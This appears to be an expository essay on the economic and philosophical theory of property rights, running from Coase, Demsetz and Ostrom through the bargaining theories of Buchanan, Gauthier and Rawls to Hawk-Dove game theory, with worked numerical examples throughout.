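Suppose the rancher has two steers, and a third would earn him $2 a year after all expenses except crop damage. (Coase leaves this figure open.) If the law makes him pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3, so he does without it. If he owes nothing, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of the animal, and the rancher will accept anything above $2, so he still does without it. If the steer would earn him $4, he keeps it under either rule, because it earns more than the $3 of damage it does. The rule affects how much money each man ends up with, but not the size of the herd. Later economists called this result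 the Coase theorem. It holds that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the most productive use whoever holds the right. Rights must be clear because otherwise neither man knows who must pay whom.

Bargaining can even improve on a rule that makes the rancher pay for all the damage. In another of Coase's examples, a field costs $10 to cultivate and yields a crop worth $12, but the cattle destroy $3 worth of it. With full compensation, the farmer still makes a $2 profit and keeps planting, even though the surviving crop is worth only $9, less than it cost to grow. Both would gain if the rancher instead paid the farmer more than $2 but less than $3 to leave the field unplanted.

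Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic. People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. If this costs the rancher and the farmer $2 between them, they will not bargain over the steer that earns $2 and destroys $3 of crops, because removing it gains them only $1. A rancher who is liable for the damage will give up the steer anyway, but one who is not liable will keep it, leaving the two men together $1 a year poorer than they could be. When bargaining is costly, the assignment of the right can therefore affect how much they produce, and a judge who wants them to produce as much as possible has a reason to favour one side.

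Bargaining can also fail because people bluff. The rancher might threaten to enlarge his herd just to raise the farmer's offer. Coase admitted this, but he treated such bluffs as preliminaries to a deal and did not show that a deal always follows.

Coase did not conclude that markets solve every problem of this kind. One firm could buy both the ranch and the farm and settle the matter internally. A government could regulate, which he thought might well work better where smoke affects many people. Sometimes putting up with the harm would cost the least. He believed that economists overrated regulation, but he said that only detailed study of how each method works in practice could show when to use each one.

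### A pasture with and without an owner

In Coase's examples, the party who is paid to stop can keep his promise. On a pasture open to everyone, nobody can sell a promise to keep it clear, because somebody else may graze animals there.

Suppose that *n* animals on a pasture together produce *n*(100 − *n*) worth of milk and meat a year, and that each costs 20 to keep. Each animal then produces 100 − *n*, which falls with every extra animal because there is less grass for the rest. A single owner's profit is *n*(100 − *n*) − 20*n*, or *n*(80 − *n*), so an owner who wants the largest possible profit keeps 40 animals. Each of them produces 60 and costs 20, and the owner makes 1,600.

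If anyone may use the pasture, herders keep adding animals as long as one more covers its own cost. They stop at 80, when each animal produces only 20 and the herders together make no profit. The eightieth animal brings its herder 20 but reduces what each of the other 79 animals produces by 1. That loss of 79 is an externality. The herder has no reason to count it, but a single owner would, because he would own all the animals.

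The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this story famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He thought the remedy was either private ownership or some form of public coercion. Wolloch notes in *Before the Tragedy of the Commons* (2018) that Hardin acknowledged a precedent in William Forster Lloyd, who in 1833 had compared the effects of grazing cattle on enclosed and common land.

Enclosing the pasture raises its yearly profit from zero to 1,600, but the owner then has to keep other people's animals out. If policing costs 500 a year, enclosure yields a net gain of 1,100. If it costs 1,700, enclosure loses 100, and the herders do better to leave the pasture open, even though it is overgrazed.

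### Demsetz on when property appears

Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, used this comparison to explain how property rights arise. He argued that they develop when the gains from internalising externalities become larger than the cost of doing so. Internalising an effect means making the person who decides take it into account. Demsetz expected new technology and new markets to lead to new rights because they change the gains and the costs.

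If a new market doubled the price of the pasture's milk and meat, an owner would keep 45 animals and make 4,050, while open access would still yield nothing. Enclosure would then be worthwhile even if policing cost 1,700. If the price halved instead, enclosure would be worth only 450, which is less than even the cheaper policing would cost.

Demsetz thought that private ownership also had the perhaps greater advantage of making it easier to bargain over the externalities that remain. He imagines a farmer on common land who offers to pay an engineer to stop building a dam. The engineer can promise to stop, but he cannot promise that another engineer will not take over, since he has no right to keep anyone off the site. The farmer would have to bargain with the whole community. If the engineer owned the site, the farmer could deal with him alone.

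The same reasoning applies to people not yet born. A private owner can sell his land, so he gains by keeping it in a condition that future buyers will pay for, even those who will use it after his death. On common land, someone who pays the other users to preserve the soil gets nothing he can sell.

### The Montagnais and the fur trade

Demsetz's main evidence concerns the Montagnais, an Innu people who lived around Quebec. He relied on the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock, who had found a close connection between their private hunting rights and the commercial fur trade. A Jesuit who spent the winter of 1633–34 with them described nothing like private land. They hunted mainly for food, and one hunter's success did the others little harm. The fur trade made beavers more valuable and increased hunting. By the early eighteenth century, families around Quebec were marking hunting grounds by cutting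 their crests into trees, and by the middle of the century the boundaries were fairly stable. Some families divided their territory into quarters, hunted one each year, and kept a central tract in reserve.

Demsetz contrasts this with the Indians of the south-western plains, who did not develop such rights. He gives two reasons. The plains had no animals of comparable commercial value before Europeans brought cattle. And unlike beavers, which stay near their lodges, grazing herds wander, so a family would have found it costly to keep them on its own land.

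Later research has undermined much of this account. Morantz's *Foreword* (2018), a history of the long dispute over these territories, reports general agreement that the system is "old" and argues that it suited winter hunting whether or not anyone was buying furs. The evidence comes mainly from the Cree of James Bay, not the Montagnais. A trading-post journal of 1745 refers to "trespass" in marten trapping, and a source on the late 1600s mentions hunting territories but does not make clear whether families or whole bands held them. These records weaken the claim that the trade created the territories, but they cannot show what people did before the trade, since Carlos and Lewis date the first firms dealing only in furs to the late sixteenth century.

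"Private" is also a poor description of these territories. Morantz explains that among the Cree, groups of several households used each territory under an elder, the "hunting boss", whom one anthropologist calls a custodian and not a private owner. His authority came from his knowledge of the animals, and it made him responsible for the group's welfare. Krier (2008) points out in *The Evolution of Property Rights* that the rule against trespass was narrower than Demsetz suggested. A hungry man could kill and eat beaver on another's land, as long as he did not sell the fur.

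The territories did not save the beaver either. Carlos and Lewis (1993), in *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay*, simulated beaver numbers around three posts of the Hudson's Bay Company between 1700 and 1763. Numbers fell around all three, and hunters overharvested around Albany and York, where competition from French traders had led the company to pay more for furs. The higher prices increased hunting faster than any exclusive rights could restrain it, although on Demsetz's theory they should have strengthened the case for such rights. By 1929 beaver were so scarce around James Bay that a company trader and local hunters began setting up sanctuaries, with a ten-year ban on trapping. The trader based the sanctuaries on the existing family territories, and the beaver recovered.

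The part of Demsetz's case that holds up best is his comparison between kinds of animal. Morantz notes that the Cree and Innu who hunted migratory caribou do not seem to have relied on family territories either. This supports the idea that people divide land when they can contain the animals on it, but it does not show that rising prices produced private owners.

### Who puts up the fence?

Theories like Demsetz's show that a group would gain from dividing its pasture, but not how the group comes to divide it. Krier calls this their most familiar and fatal difficulty. Herders overgraze because they cannot all agree to hold back. The same problem would seem to keep them from agreeing on boundaries, or on a government to enforce them, because each would rather leave the work of organising to someone else.

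Demsetz said that property rules usually change gradually, through custom and court decisions. He thought this could happen without anyone intending it, and that in a society that valued efficiency, rules would last if they dealt well with externalities. This suggests selection, but he did not explain what would remove a bad rule that benefits powerful people.

Krier (2009), in *Evolutionary Theory and the Origin of Property Rights*, proposes combining two theories. Simple property could have arisen without any agreement, roughly as Hume supposed, as people came to respect whoever already possessed a thing. Demsetz's approach would then explain the more complex systems that came later. This proposal removes the need for a founding agreement, but it also means that the efficiency argument explains less, because a society must already have some settled rights and some means of collective decision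 before anyone can act on the comparison of costs and benefits.

Even a modern government may be slow to create property rights that would improve efficiency. In *Reconsidering the Evolution of Private Property*, Wyman examines why tradable fishing quotas took so long to develop in American federal waters after the country extended its jurisdiction to 200 miles in 1976. Wyman concludes that a large gap remains between theories of property and how property actually evolves.

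The theory can also become circular. If property appears, its defenders can say that the gains must have exceeded the costs, and if it does not, that the costs must have been too high. A fair test needs a cost or gain that can be observed independently of whether property appeared. Barbed wire, for example, made fencing cheaper and, as Krier notes, encouraged ranchers to divide up open grazing land. Economists have since looked for similar evidence in field studies of land titling.

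### Commons that last

Hardin's pasture had neither an owner nor rules. *Savagery, civilization, and property III* (2018) points out that both he and Lloyd described herders with no property rights in their pasture, and that historical work on actual common pastures contradicts their accounts. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, families owned their gardens and hay meadows separately but shared the high summer pastures. A rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send up more cows than he could feed through the winter, and the official who enforced it kept half the fines.

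Ostrom compared commons that had lasted for generations with others that had failed, and found eight features typical of those that lasted:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious offences.
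- Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
- The government lets them make their own rules.
- In large systems, smaller groups manage parts of the resource within larger ones.

On the imaginary pasture, ten households could agree to keep four animals each and make the same 1,600 in total as a single owner, or 160 apiece. A household that secretly added a fifth animal would make 195, while each of the others would lose 4. A fine of 40 would remove the temptation if the others always noticed. If the households only shut out strangers and set no limit on their own animals, they would end up with about 73 animals and make only about 530 between them.

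Krier observes that overuse depends on each person keeping what he takes, and that full sharing tempts people to shirk instead. Sharing the produce would therefore cure overgrazing but discourage people from keeping animals at all. If the ten households pooled their milk and meat but each paid for its own animals, the first household to put out an animal would pay 20 and receive a tenth of the 99 it produced, so nobody would keep any.

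A defender of private property can answer that Ostrom's commoners are owners too, as a group. Krier, borrowing a phrase from the legal scholar Carol Rose, describes such land as a commons on the inside and property on the outside. The defender can add that some of Ostrom's cases failed, including two Turkish fisheries, and that success is harder where users are numerous or keep changing. These points are reasonable, but anyone who makes them accepts that the choice is wider than Hardin believed. Hardin later said that he should have written of an *unmanaged* commons. Krier thinks that Demsetz's comparison, done properly, predicts no single direction of change. Group ownership is harder to negotiate, but it can spread risk, as the rule about hungry hunters did, and some land works better in one large piece.

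### Too many owners

The legal scholar Michael Heller argued in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998) that a resource can be wasted when too many people hold rights to it, not only when it has no owner. He had noticed that many Moscow shops stood empty in the early 1990s while traders sold plenty of goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Different bodies held the rights to lease a shop, to sell it, to decide its use and to collect the rent. Any of them could block a new tenant, so traders found it easier to put up kiosks.

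Suppose a shop would earn a trader 100, but ten offices can each veto it. If each office asks 12 for its consent, the trader would have to pay 120, so he doesn't open the shop and they all get nothing. This is an anticommons, in which people use a resource too little because too many others can exclude them. An open pasture has the opposite problem, since people overuse it when nobody can exclude anyone.

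Coase and Demsetz had already described some of the remedies. One party can buy out the rest. Shareholders in a corporation leave most decisions to a few managers, and a shareholder who dislikes the result can sell without asking the others. The law can also help, for example by letting any co-owner of land insist on dividing it. But buying people out works badly when each has a reason to be the last to sell. Lawmakers therefore do better to avoid giving many people vetoes in the first place, and efficiency can be a reason against creating a right as well as for it.

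### Who should own

Ben would first ask why the pasture should belong to Anna, and an efficiency argument gives her little to say in reply. Demsetz, explaining the benefits of private land, assigns the titles at random, in plots of random size, and lets the owners trade until the plots suit their uses. Whether Anna or Ben owns the pasture, 40 animals will graze there, so ownership affects only who gets the 1,600.

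Demsetz applies this reasoning even to slavery. He argues that a firm with slaves will take into account what they lose by their captivity if they may offer to buy their freedom. He says that giving each person a right to his own labour would internalise the loss just as well, but with a different distribution of wealth.

The argument leaves out a lot, because it can count both slavery and freedom as efficient. Suppose a man's labour is worth 500 to a slaveholder. The man can raise only 400 from his expected earnings as a free man, so the slaveholder refuses to sell. If the law had made him free from the start, he would not have sold his freedom even for 2,000. Neither starting point leads to a trade that both would accept, so each counts as efficient. What people will pay depends on what they own, and here the dispute is over whether the man owns himself. If the law also says that a slave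 can own nothing, he cannot make an offer at all.

Demsetz acknowledged that wealth could affect the outcome in a footnote about military conscripts buying their way out of service. Coase set "questions of equity" aside. Many economists would add that a government can use property rules to make society richer and then share the gains through taxes. This is a good answer when the stakes are money and the government does share the gains, but a slave would not regard a yearly grant as a substitute for freedom.

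The pasture figures have a similar problem. Open access yields "nothing" only if the herders count their time as a cost, at the wage they could earn elsewhere. If enclosure halves the number of animals and the displaced herders find no other work, they lose their living, and the 1,600 overstates the community's gain. The result also depends on who belongs to the community. According to Legal History Blog's *Greer on the "Outer Commons" and the Dispossession of Native Americans* (2012), the historian Allan Greer found that colonists in North America more typically displaced indigenous people by grazing animals on "waste" land, which the colonists claimed a collective right to use, than by enclosing private plots.

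An efficiency argument therefore justifies having some system of rights over a resource, and can favour one system over another once the costs of policing and bargaining are known. It seldom justifies a particular person's holding, though there are partial exceptions. Where bargaining is costly, a court has a reason to give the right to the party who can use it most productively. The need to encourage planting and Bentham's concern for settled expectations can also favour a particular owner. But these reasons support Anna only as a planter or an established owner, and would support anyone else in her position.

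They also allow the gains to be shared. The ten households could rent out the pasture each year to the highest bidder. If policing costs 500, a bidder would pay up to 1,100, and each household could collect 110 without owning any animals. This is as efficient as giving the whole pasture to Anna.

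## Rights as the terms of a bargain (1974–1986)

Efficiency arguments seldom settle whether Anna or Ben should own the pasture. Bargaining theory, the study of how people divide a gain available only if they agree, offers one way to do so. Each party's share depends on the disagreement point, which is what each would get without an agreement, because someone who would do well anyway can hold out for more. The American economist James Buchanan set this point at whatever people could take and hold by force. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier objected that nobody would willingly keep an agreement made on those terms, and tried to exclude gains made by force from the disagreement point.

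### What fighting would leave

Buchanan (1975), in *The Limits of Liberty*, imagines Robin Hood and Little John meeting in the middle of a footbridge with room for only one of them. No natural rule settles who must back off. If Little John owns the bridge and both men know that somebody will enforce his right, Robin Hood can pay to cross without a fight. Buchanan thought that people need such boundaries even when the boundaries are arbitrary. He also wanted to explain where they would fall without assuming, as Hobbes had, that people are roughly equal.

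His explanation, in the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, begins with what his colleague Winston Bush called the "natural distribution". Without law, each person divides his effort between producing goods, guarding them and stealing other people's. These choices settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only his own choice. Nobody owns anything yet, but each person can predict fairly well what he will end up with, and he can bargain from that position.

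Suppose Anna and Ben each grow 10 units of food and spend the equivalent of 3 guarding it. Anna is the better thief and takes 2 from Ben.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Grown | 10 | 10 |
| Spent on guarding | −3 | −3 |
| Theft | +2 | −2 |
| Natural distribution | 9 | 5 |
| Settlement, if they share the saving equally | 12 | 8 |

If both disarm, they save the 6 units they now spend on guarding. Any division that gives Anna more than 9 and Ben more than 5 leaves both better off, and Buchanan's theory does not single out any of these divisions. An equal share of the saving would bring them to 12 and 8. The first agreement need only limit what each does to the other, and neither has to concede that the other deserves their share.

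They could instead adopt Locke's rule that people keep what they produce. Each would then have 10, which is only 1 more than Anna would get by fighting and 5 more than Ben would. Buchanan thought people might well choose this rule because it is simple and known to everyone. That makes it a focal point, an outcome that parties settle on because each expects the others to notice it. In his theory, the rule has no other advantage over other settlements that both would accept.

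### When the balance of strength changes

Now suppose that Anna becomes a much better thief and could take 6 units from Ben. Fighting would leave her with 13 and him with 1. She will want to renegotiate the old settlement, which gives her only 12. Ben will have good reason to agree to talks, since he would lose 7 of his 8 units in a fight. Fighting would still waste 6 units. If they avoid it and each add half of that saving to what they would have had after a fight, Anna gets 16 and Ben gets 4, so she gains 4 units without growing any more food.

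She would also reject Locke's rule, because 10 is less than 13. Ben would have to hand over more than 3 units before she agreed to respect the rest of his crop. Buchanan concluded from cases like this that people may have to redistribute some goods before they can agree on property. In his own example, the transfer goes the other way. A poor producer lives by stealing from a good one, who does better to give him something in return for leaving the rest alone. A promise to pay for public services with a progressive income tax might persuade the poor producer just as well.

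In the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan asks why people should respect a settlement they inherited and never agreed to. He argues that they will be more willing to respect it if it gives them about what they could expect from a new round of bargaining. He imagines two men who would get 10 and 2 by fighting and have settled on 15 and 7. Years later, the richer man comes to think a fight would leave them with 6 each. He may then accept 13 for himself and 9 for the other man, because he is no longer sure of keeping 15.

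Buchanan expected officials to become reluctant to enforce rights that differed greatly from what their holders could win in a new bargain. In a large society, this reluctance threatens a richer person more than any one neighbour does. Buchanan thought that people who live off inherited land or capital would see the danger sooner than people who live by their own talents, because talented people would keep some of their advantages even in anarchy. He suspected that this partly explained why heirs to great fortunes so often campaign for justice.

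This account of reform can explain why the rich sometimes give way without assuming that they have become kinder. But the bargaining it describes also rewards threats. If every increase in Anna's strength improves her terms, she has a reason to spend on weapons before each round of talks, which uses up some of what disarmament was supposed to save.

Buchanan said that where some people are much stronger than others, the disarmament agreement may take the form of a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence. This fits badly with his respect for individual autonomy, which Hartmut Kliemt's foreword to the book describes as his deepest political concern. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, makes a case for adding a right of exit to Buchanan's theory. That right would oblige a master to offer better terms than the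 slave could get elsewhere. But a master strong enough to impose slavery could also refuse this right, so it has to come from outside the bargain.

### What each may bring to the table

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) starts from the problem of getting people to keep their word. In one of its stories, masters and slaves realize that they would all be better off if the masters gave up their whips and guards and the slaves kept serving voluntarily. But the bargain made sense for the slaves only under the threat of force, so once the masters carry out their side, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving.

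Gauthier therefore limits what people may bring to the bargain. He adapts a condition that Locke placed on taking land and that Robert Nozick had revived in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). *Right constraints* (Lehning, 1990) quotes this "proviso" as forbidding "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another", except where someone must do so to avoid becoming worse off herself. The other person's situation is worsened if he fares worse than he would have in her absence.

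Without Anna, Ben would have his 10 units and no need for a guard. Her raids leave him with 5, or later with 1, so she may not count what she takes as part of her starting position. Both therefore start at 10, however strong she becomes, and they bargain only over what they can produce together beyond that. The proviso does allow Anna to refuse help. If Ben's crop fails through no fault of hers and she will not feed him, he is no worse off than if she had never existed.

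Gauthier derives rights from this test in stages. People first acquire a right to their own bodies and abilities, because Ben could use his strength if Anna were absent, but she could not use it if he were. They then acquire a right to compensation, so if Anna dams a stream and Ben's beans die, she must compensate him for the loss. The last right is exclusive ownership of land, which is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off than before. Gauthier thinks it usually benefits everyone, because people with secure plots can specialise and trade. The results may be very unequal, because people differ in ability.

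Lehning objects that it is odd for a book about morals by agreement to start from rights the parties never agreed on, when everything else in the theory depends on those rights. He would have the parties bargain over their rights first and then over the gains from cooperation. But the first bargain would need its own disagreement point, and Anna would want it to be 13 and 1.

It is harder to give Anna a reason to accept the proviso. Gauthier's reason is that Ben will not cooperate willingly with someone who insists on keeping what she stole. This persuades Anna only if she gains more from his willing cooperation than from raiding him, so the proviso protects the weak only when they have enough to offer. If the two can produce 8 extra units together and split them, Anna gets 14, more than the 13 she could get by raiding. If they can produce only 4, she gets 12 and would rather raid.

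### Dividing the gain

Once the starting point is fair, the parties still have to divide what they produce together. Gauthier's rule for this is "minimax relative concession". Each party works out the most she could gain from any deal that left nobody worse off than at the start. Her relative concession is the fraction of this maximum that she gives up. The parties should choose the deal that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

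Suppose Anna and Ben can dig a ditch to water their fields. Water is worth twice as much on Anna's land, so she would gain 12 if she got all of it, and Ben would gain 6 if he did. They cannot pay each other in money or food. If they aimed at equal gains, she would take a third of the water and he would take two thirds, and each would gain 4. She would have conceded two thirds of her possible gain, and he only one third of his. If they divide the water equally, she gains 6 and he gains 3, and each has conceded half. Any other division would require one of them to concede more than half, so the rule picks this one.

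Gauthier thought that rational people would converge on his rule, since nobody can complain of having made the larger concession. But Ben could complain that Anna gains twice as much. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash had proposed a different rule, under which the parties choose the division with the largest product of gains. The two rules agree in the case of the ditch (6 times 3 is 18, and 4 times 4 is only 16), but in other cases they give different answers. Each rule follows from a different set of plausible assumptions, so nobody can know which division is uniquely rational without first knowing which set is right.

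### When it pays to keep agreements

The neighbours may still cheat after agreeing. Buchanan thought two people could often restrain each other, since each knows that a breach would bring back the fighting. In a large group, one person's honesty hardly affects anyone else's, so people need an outside enforcer. He compared the state to a referee whom two boys appoint for a game of marbles. The referee enforces the rules but does not decide how many marbles each boy starts with, so Buchanan rejected the view that governments define rights. He admitted he saw no obvious way to restrain the state itself.

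Gauthier hoped to reduce the need for one. He distinguishes a "straightforward maximiser", who always does whatever serves her ends best at the time, from a "constrained maximiser", who keeps fair and beneficial agreements if she expects the other side to keep them too. The constrained maximiser still raids a neighbour whom she expects to raid her, and she does not consider herself bound by a bargain that falls well short of fair. But she will leave Ben's fruit alone even when she could take it safely, because he is leaving hers alone.

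Whether this disposition benefits a person depends on how well others can recognise it. If nobody could tell the two types apart, dishonest people could easily exploit honest ones. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character imperfectly but better than by guessing.

In the raiding game from the two orchards, mutual restraint paid 2 each, mutual raiding 1 each, and a lone raid 3 to the raider and nothing to the victim. How good people's judgement has to be depends on three quantities:

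- *r* is the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and both hold back.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will trust him and lose her fruit.

In all other meetings both sides raid. On average, a constrained maximiser gets 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*, and a straightforward maximiser gets 1 + 2*rq*. The constrained maximiser does better when *p*/*q* is greater than (1 + *r*)/*r*.

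If half the population is honest, *p* must be more than three times *q* for honest people to do better than cheats. Suppose honest people recognise each other in two thirds of their meetings (*p*) and are exploited in a fifth of their meetings with cheats (*q*). They average about 1.23, and the cheats 1.20. If *q* rises to a quarter, honest people average about 1.21 and cheats 1.25. When only one person in ten is honest, *p* must be more than eleven times *q*, so if *p* is still two thirds, cheats can exploit honest people in no more than about 6 per cent of their meetings.

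Gauthier's general condition covers any prisoner's dilemma of this kind. Rescale the payoffs so that the lone victim gets 0 and the lone raider gets 1, and call the payoff from mutual raiding *u* and the payoff from mutual restraint *v*. Being constrained then pays when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*)/(*v* − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*u* / [*r*(*v* − *u*)].

The first term grows as the gain from cheating rises relative to the gain from cooperating, and the second grows as honest people become rarer. Honesty is therefore easier to sustain than to start, because a few honest people among many cheats will do badly unless they are excellent judges of character or can find each other and avoid everyone else.

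Gauthier's account improves on Hobbes's reply to the Fool, which relied on the chance that the breach would be discovered afterwards. Gauthier argues that people may recognise the Fool's character beforehand and refuse to deal with him, so he never gets the opportunity to cheat. But someone who can pass for honest still gains from cheating, so cheats have a reason to get better at seeming honest.

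Franssen (1994) raises a related objection in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. He argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation treats the proportion of honest people and the rate of successful deception as fixed. If everyone else is also choosing what kind of person to be, those numbers depend on the choices they are supposed to guide. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, adds that Gauthier does not explain how people acquire the disposition. A person may see that she would do better if she were trustworthy and still be tempted when Ben isn't looking.

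### Rawls and the trumpeter

Even without theft, a bargain can favour the person who minds less if talks fail. In 1955 the British philosopher Richard Braithwaite imagined a pianist, Luke, and a trumpeter, Matthew, who live on either side of a thin wall and can practise only in the same hour each evening. Each would most like to play alone. If they cannot agree, Matthew would rather have both playing than neither, while Luke would prefer silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless. Braithwaite's solution gave Matthew 27 evenings for every 16 of Luke's, and Nash's gives Matthew about nine in every ten.

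John Rawls discussed this example in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and denied that sharing according to people's power to threaten could be fair. He used Hume's circumstances of justice, including a rough equality of strength, to explain why people need rules of justice, but he did not let strength influence which rules they choose. His parties choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or tastes. If Anna does not know whether she will be Anna or Ben, she cannot hold out for 16 units and leave him 4. Rawls thought that people in this position would allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off. They would prefer 10 units each to 16 and 4, but might prefer 13 and 11 to either if a larger share led Anna to grow more.

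Gauthier and Rawls disagree most sharply about what people would have had on their own. Gauthier subtracts this amount before dividing the rest. Lehning reports that Rawls saw no sense in calculating how much better off each person is than if she had never belonged to society and adjusting her benefits to match. Like Rawls, Gauthier imagines an impartial chooser who does not know which person she is. This ignorance stops her from slanting the rules towards herself, but the rules she picks still let the able profit from their abilities.

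Rawls's solution is harder to justify to the real Anna, who knows that she is strong. If she asks why she should accept terms that she would have chosen behind the veil of ignorance, Rawls can appeal only to her wish to live with others on fair terms. Buchanan's theory does not depend on such a wish, but Ben gets only 4 units under it.

### People with nothing to bargain with

Suppose a third neighbour, Clara, has a severe disability and can neither grow food nor steal it. The others lose nothing by ignoring her, so she has no place in Buchanan's disarmament agreement. Buchanan even allowed that the strongest might eliminate some of the others before any bargaining began. Gauthier's proviso does not clearly help her either. In a passage that Lehning quotes, Gauthier first says that nobody may take advantage of "any other persons", then corrects this to "any other co-operator". He accepted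 that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit, which leaves them in much the same position as Hume's rational creatures too weak to resist.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), traced the fault to the idea of a contract for mutual advantage. She argued that such theories confuse the question of who designs the rules with the question of whom the rules are for. A person who cannot take part in negotiations may still have a claim to justice. Her criticism also applies to Rawls, because his parties know they are choosing for people who can all contribute to society over a full life, and he postponed the question of severe disability until after they had chosen the basic principles. Nussbaum's own theory is status-based, since it starts from the dignity of each creature and what it needs to flourish.

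Contractarians can answer some of this on their own terms. Anna may lose her health, and she will grow old if she lives, so she has a selfish reason to want rules that protect people who cannot work. The ability to contribute also depends partly on the rules, since they can require the ramp that lets a clerk in a wheelchair work in an office. These replies cover many disabled people, but not someone born with a condition that the bargainers know they do not have and that no accommodation would overcome.

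A person without bargaining power may still be safe if someone who has it cares about her. If Clara is Ben's daughter, he can refuse any settlement that leaves her unprotected, and Anna will accept the extra clause if she needs his agreement. Laws that protect children might arise in this way. This reply requires Gauthier to relax his assumption that bargainers take no interest in one another's welfare, but he adopted it to make the argument more demanding, and few real parents fit it. However, an orphan whom nobody loves gets no protection, and a girl whose father would sell her must rely on him to bargain for her. Even when a child is protected, her rights rest on her father's concern for her, as a rule against shooting his dog would rest on his concern for the dog.

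Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis proposed a larger change in *Justice through Trust* (2005). They argued that contract theorists should model justice on how people build trust, because bargaining gives each party a reason to exclude anyone with little to offer. Trust does not require equal strength or equal contributions, and people often trust those who could easily harm them, as patients trust nurses. A society that abandons its weakest members also gives everyone else reason to wonder who will be next, so even the strong have a reason to include people like Clara.

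This reason is strongest when nobody can be sure that a rule will never exclude them. Most people could become disabled, and they have disabled relatives and friends, so a rule that excluded disabled people would worry almost everyone. People are less alarmed by a rule that they never expect to exclude them. For example, they have slaughtered pigs for thousands of years without trusting their neighbours any less.

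## Property as a convention nobody designed (1973–1994)

Many spiders, insects, birds and mammals leave a territory alone if another of their species already holds it. They cannot bargain over it, as the neighbours in Buchanan's and Gauthier's theories do, and no government protects it. In the 1970s biologists used game theory to explain this restraint. The economist Robert Sugden later applied their model to people, to show how the convention Hume described could arise. The economist David Friedman started instead from how people single out one solution among many, and described rights as lines that people will make large sacrifices to defend.

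### Hawks and Doves

John Maynard Smith and George Price brought game theory into biology in 1973. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), Maynard Smith recalled that this seemed unexpected at first, because classical game theory assumes rational players. The animals in these models inherit a way of behaving rather than working out what is best for them, and those that do well leave more offspring that behave the same way.

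Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, consider two animals that want the same thing. A "Hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt. A "Dove" only displays, and retreats if the other animal attacks. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and an injury is worth −10. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or getting hurt, so each gets −3 on average. When two Doves meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize, so each gets 2 on average. The table shows what the animal on the left gets.

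| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

Neither type can take over. A Hawk among Doves gets 4 every time, while Doves get 2 from each other, so Hawks multiply. A Dove among Hawks gets nothing, but that is better than the −3 Hawks get from each other, so Doves multiply. The two types do equally well when 40 per cent of the population are Hawks. A Hawk then averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a Dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The same result follows if every animal plays Hawk 40 per cent of the time. In general, the proportion is the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury.

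If they were all Doves, they would average 2. They lose the other 0.8 through fighting, since two Hawks meet in 16 per cent of contests and each of these fights causes an injury that reduces the pair's combined payoff by 10.

### The holder keeps it

Now suppose that one animal always arrives at the prize before the other, that both know which came first, and that each is first half the time. An animal can then follow a strategy that Maynard Smith called "Bourgeois", in which it fights if it holds the prize and yields if it doesn't. Two animals that follow this strategy never fight, because only one holds the prize and the other yields. Each gets 4 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 2.

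Neither a Hawk nor a Dove can do as well among them.

- A Hawk finds itself the intruder half the time, and its fight with the holder gives it −3. The other half it is the holder, and gets 4 because the intruder yields. It averages 0.5.
- A Dove gets nothing as the intruder. As the holder it faces an intruder that will not fight either, so it has an even chance of the prize, worth 2. It averages 1.

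Bourgeois is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once everyone follows it, no rare alternative can do better. A University of Maryland teaching slide gives the general payoffs when the prize is worth *V* and an injury subtracts *C*. Against Bourgeois, a Hawk gets 3*V*/4 − *C*/4, a Dove gets *V*/4 and another Bourgeois gets *V*/2. Bourgeois therefore does best against itself whenever *V* is less than *C*.

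The strategy can also spread when it is rare. The first few Bourgeois animals in the mixed population average 1.2, like everyone else. But they average 2 against each other, while the rest of the population averages only 0.8 against them.

Being first need not make an animal stronger or the prize more valuable to it. Maynard Smith and Parker argued that animals could settle contests by a difference between them even if it had neither effect, but admitted that they could give no real example of such a difference.

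### The holder gives way

The same calculation works for the opposite rule, under which the holder yields and the intruder fights. Two animals that follow this rule never fight either, and they also average 2. Among them, a Hawk averages 0.5 and a Dove 1, as before. A Bourgeois animal averages −0.5, so it cannot invade. It gets −3 when it is the holder, because both sides fight, and 2 when it is the intruder, because neither does. If a population contains only followers of the two rules, the rule followed by more than half will take over.

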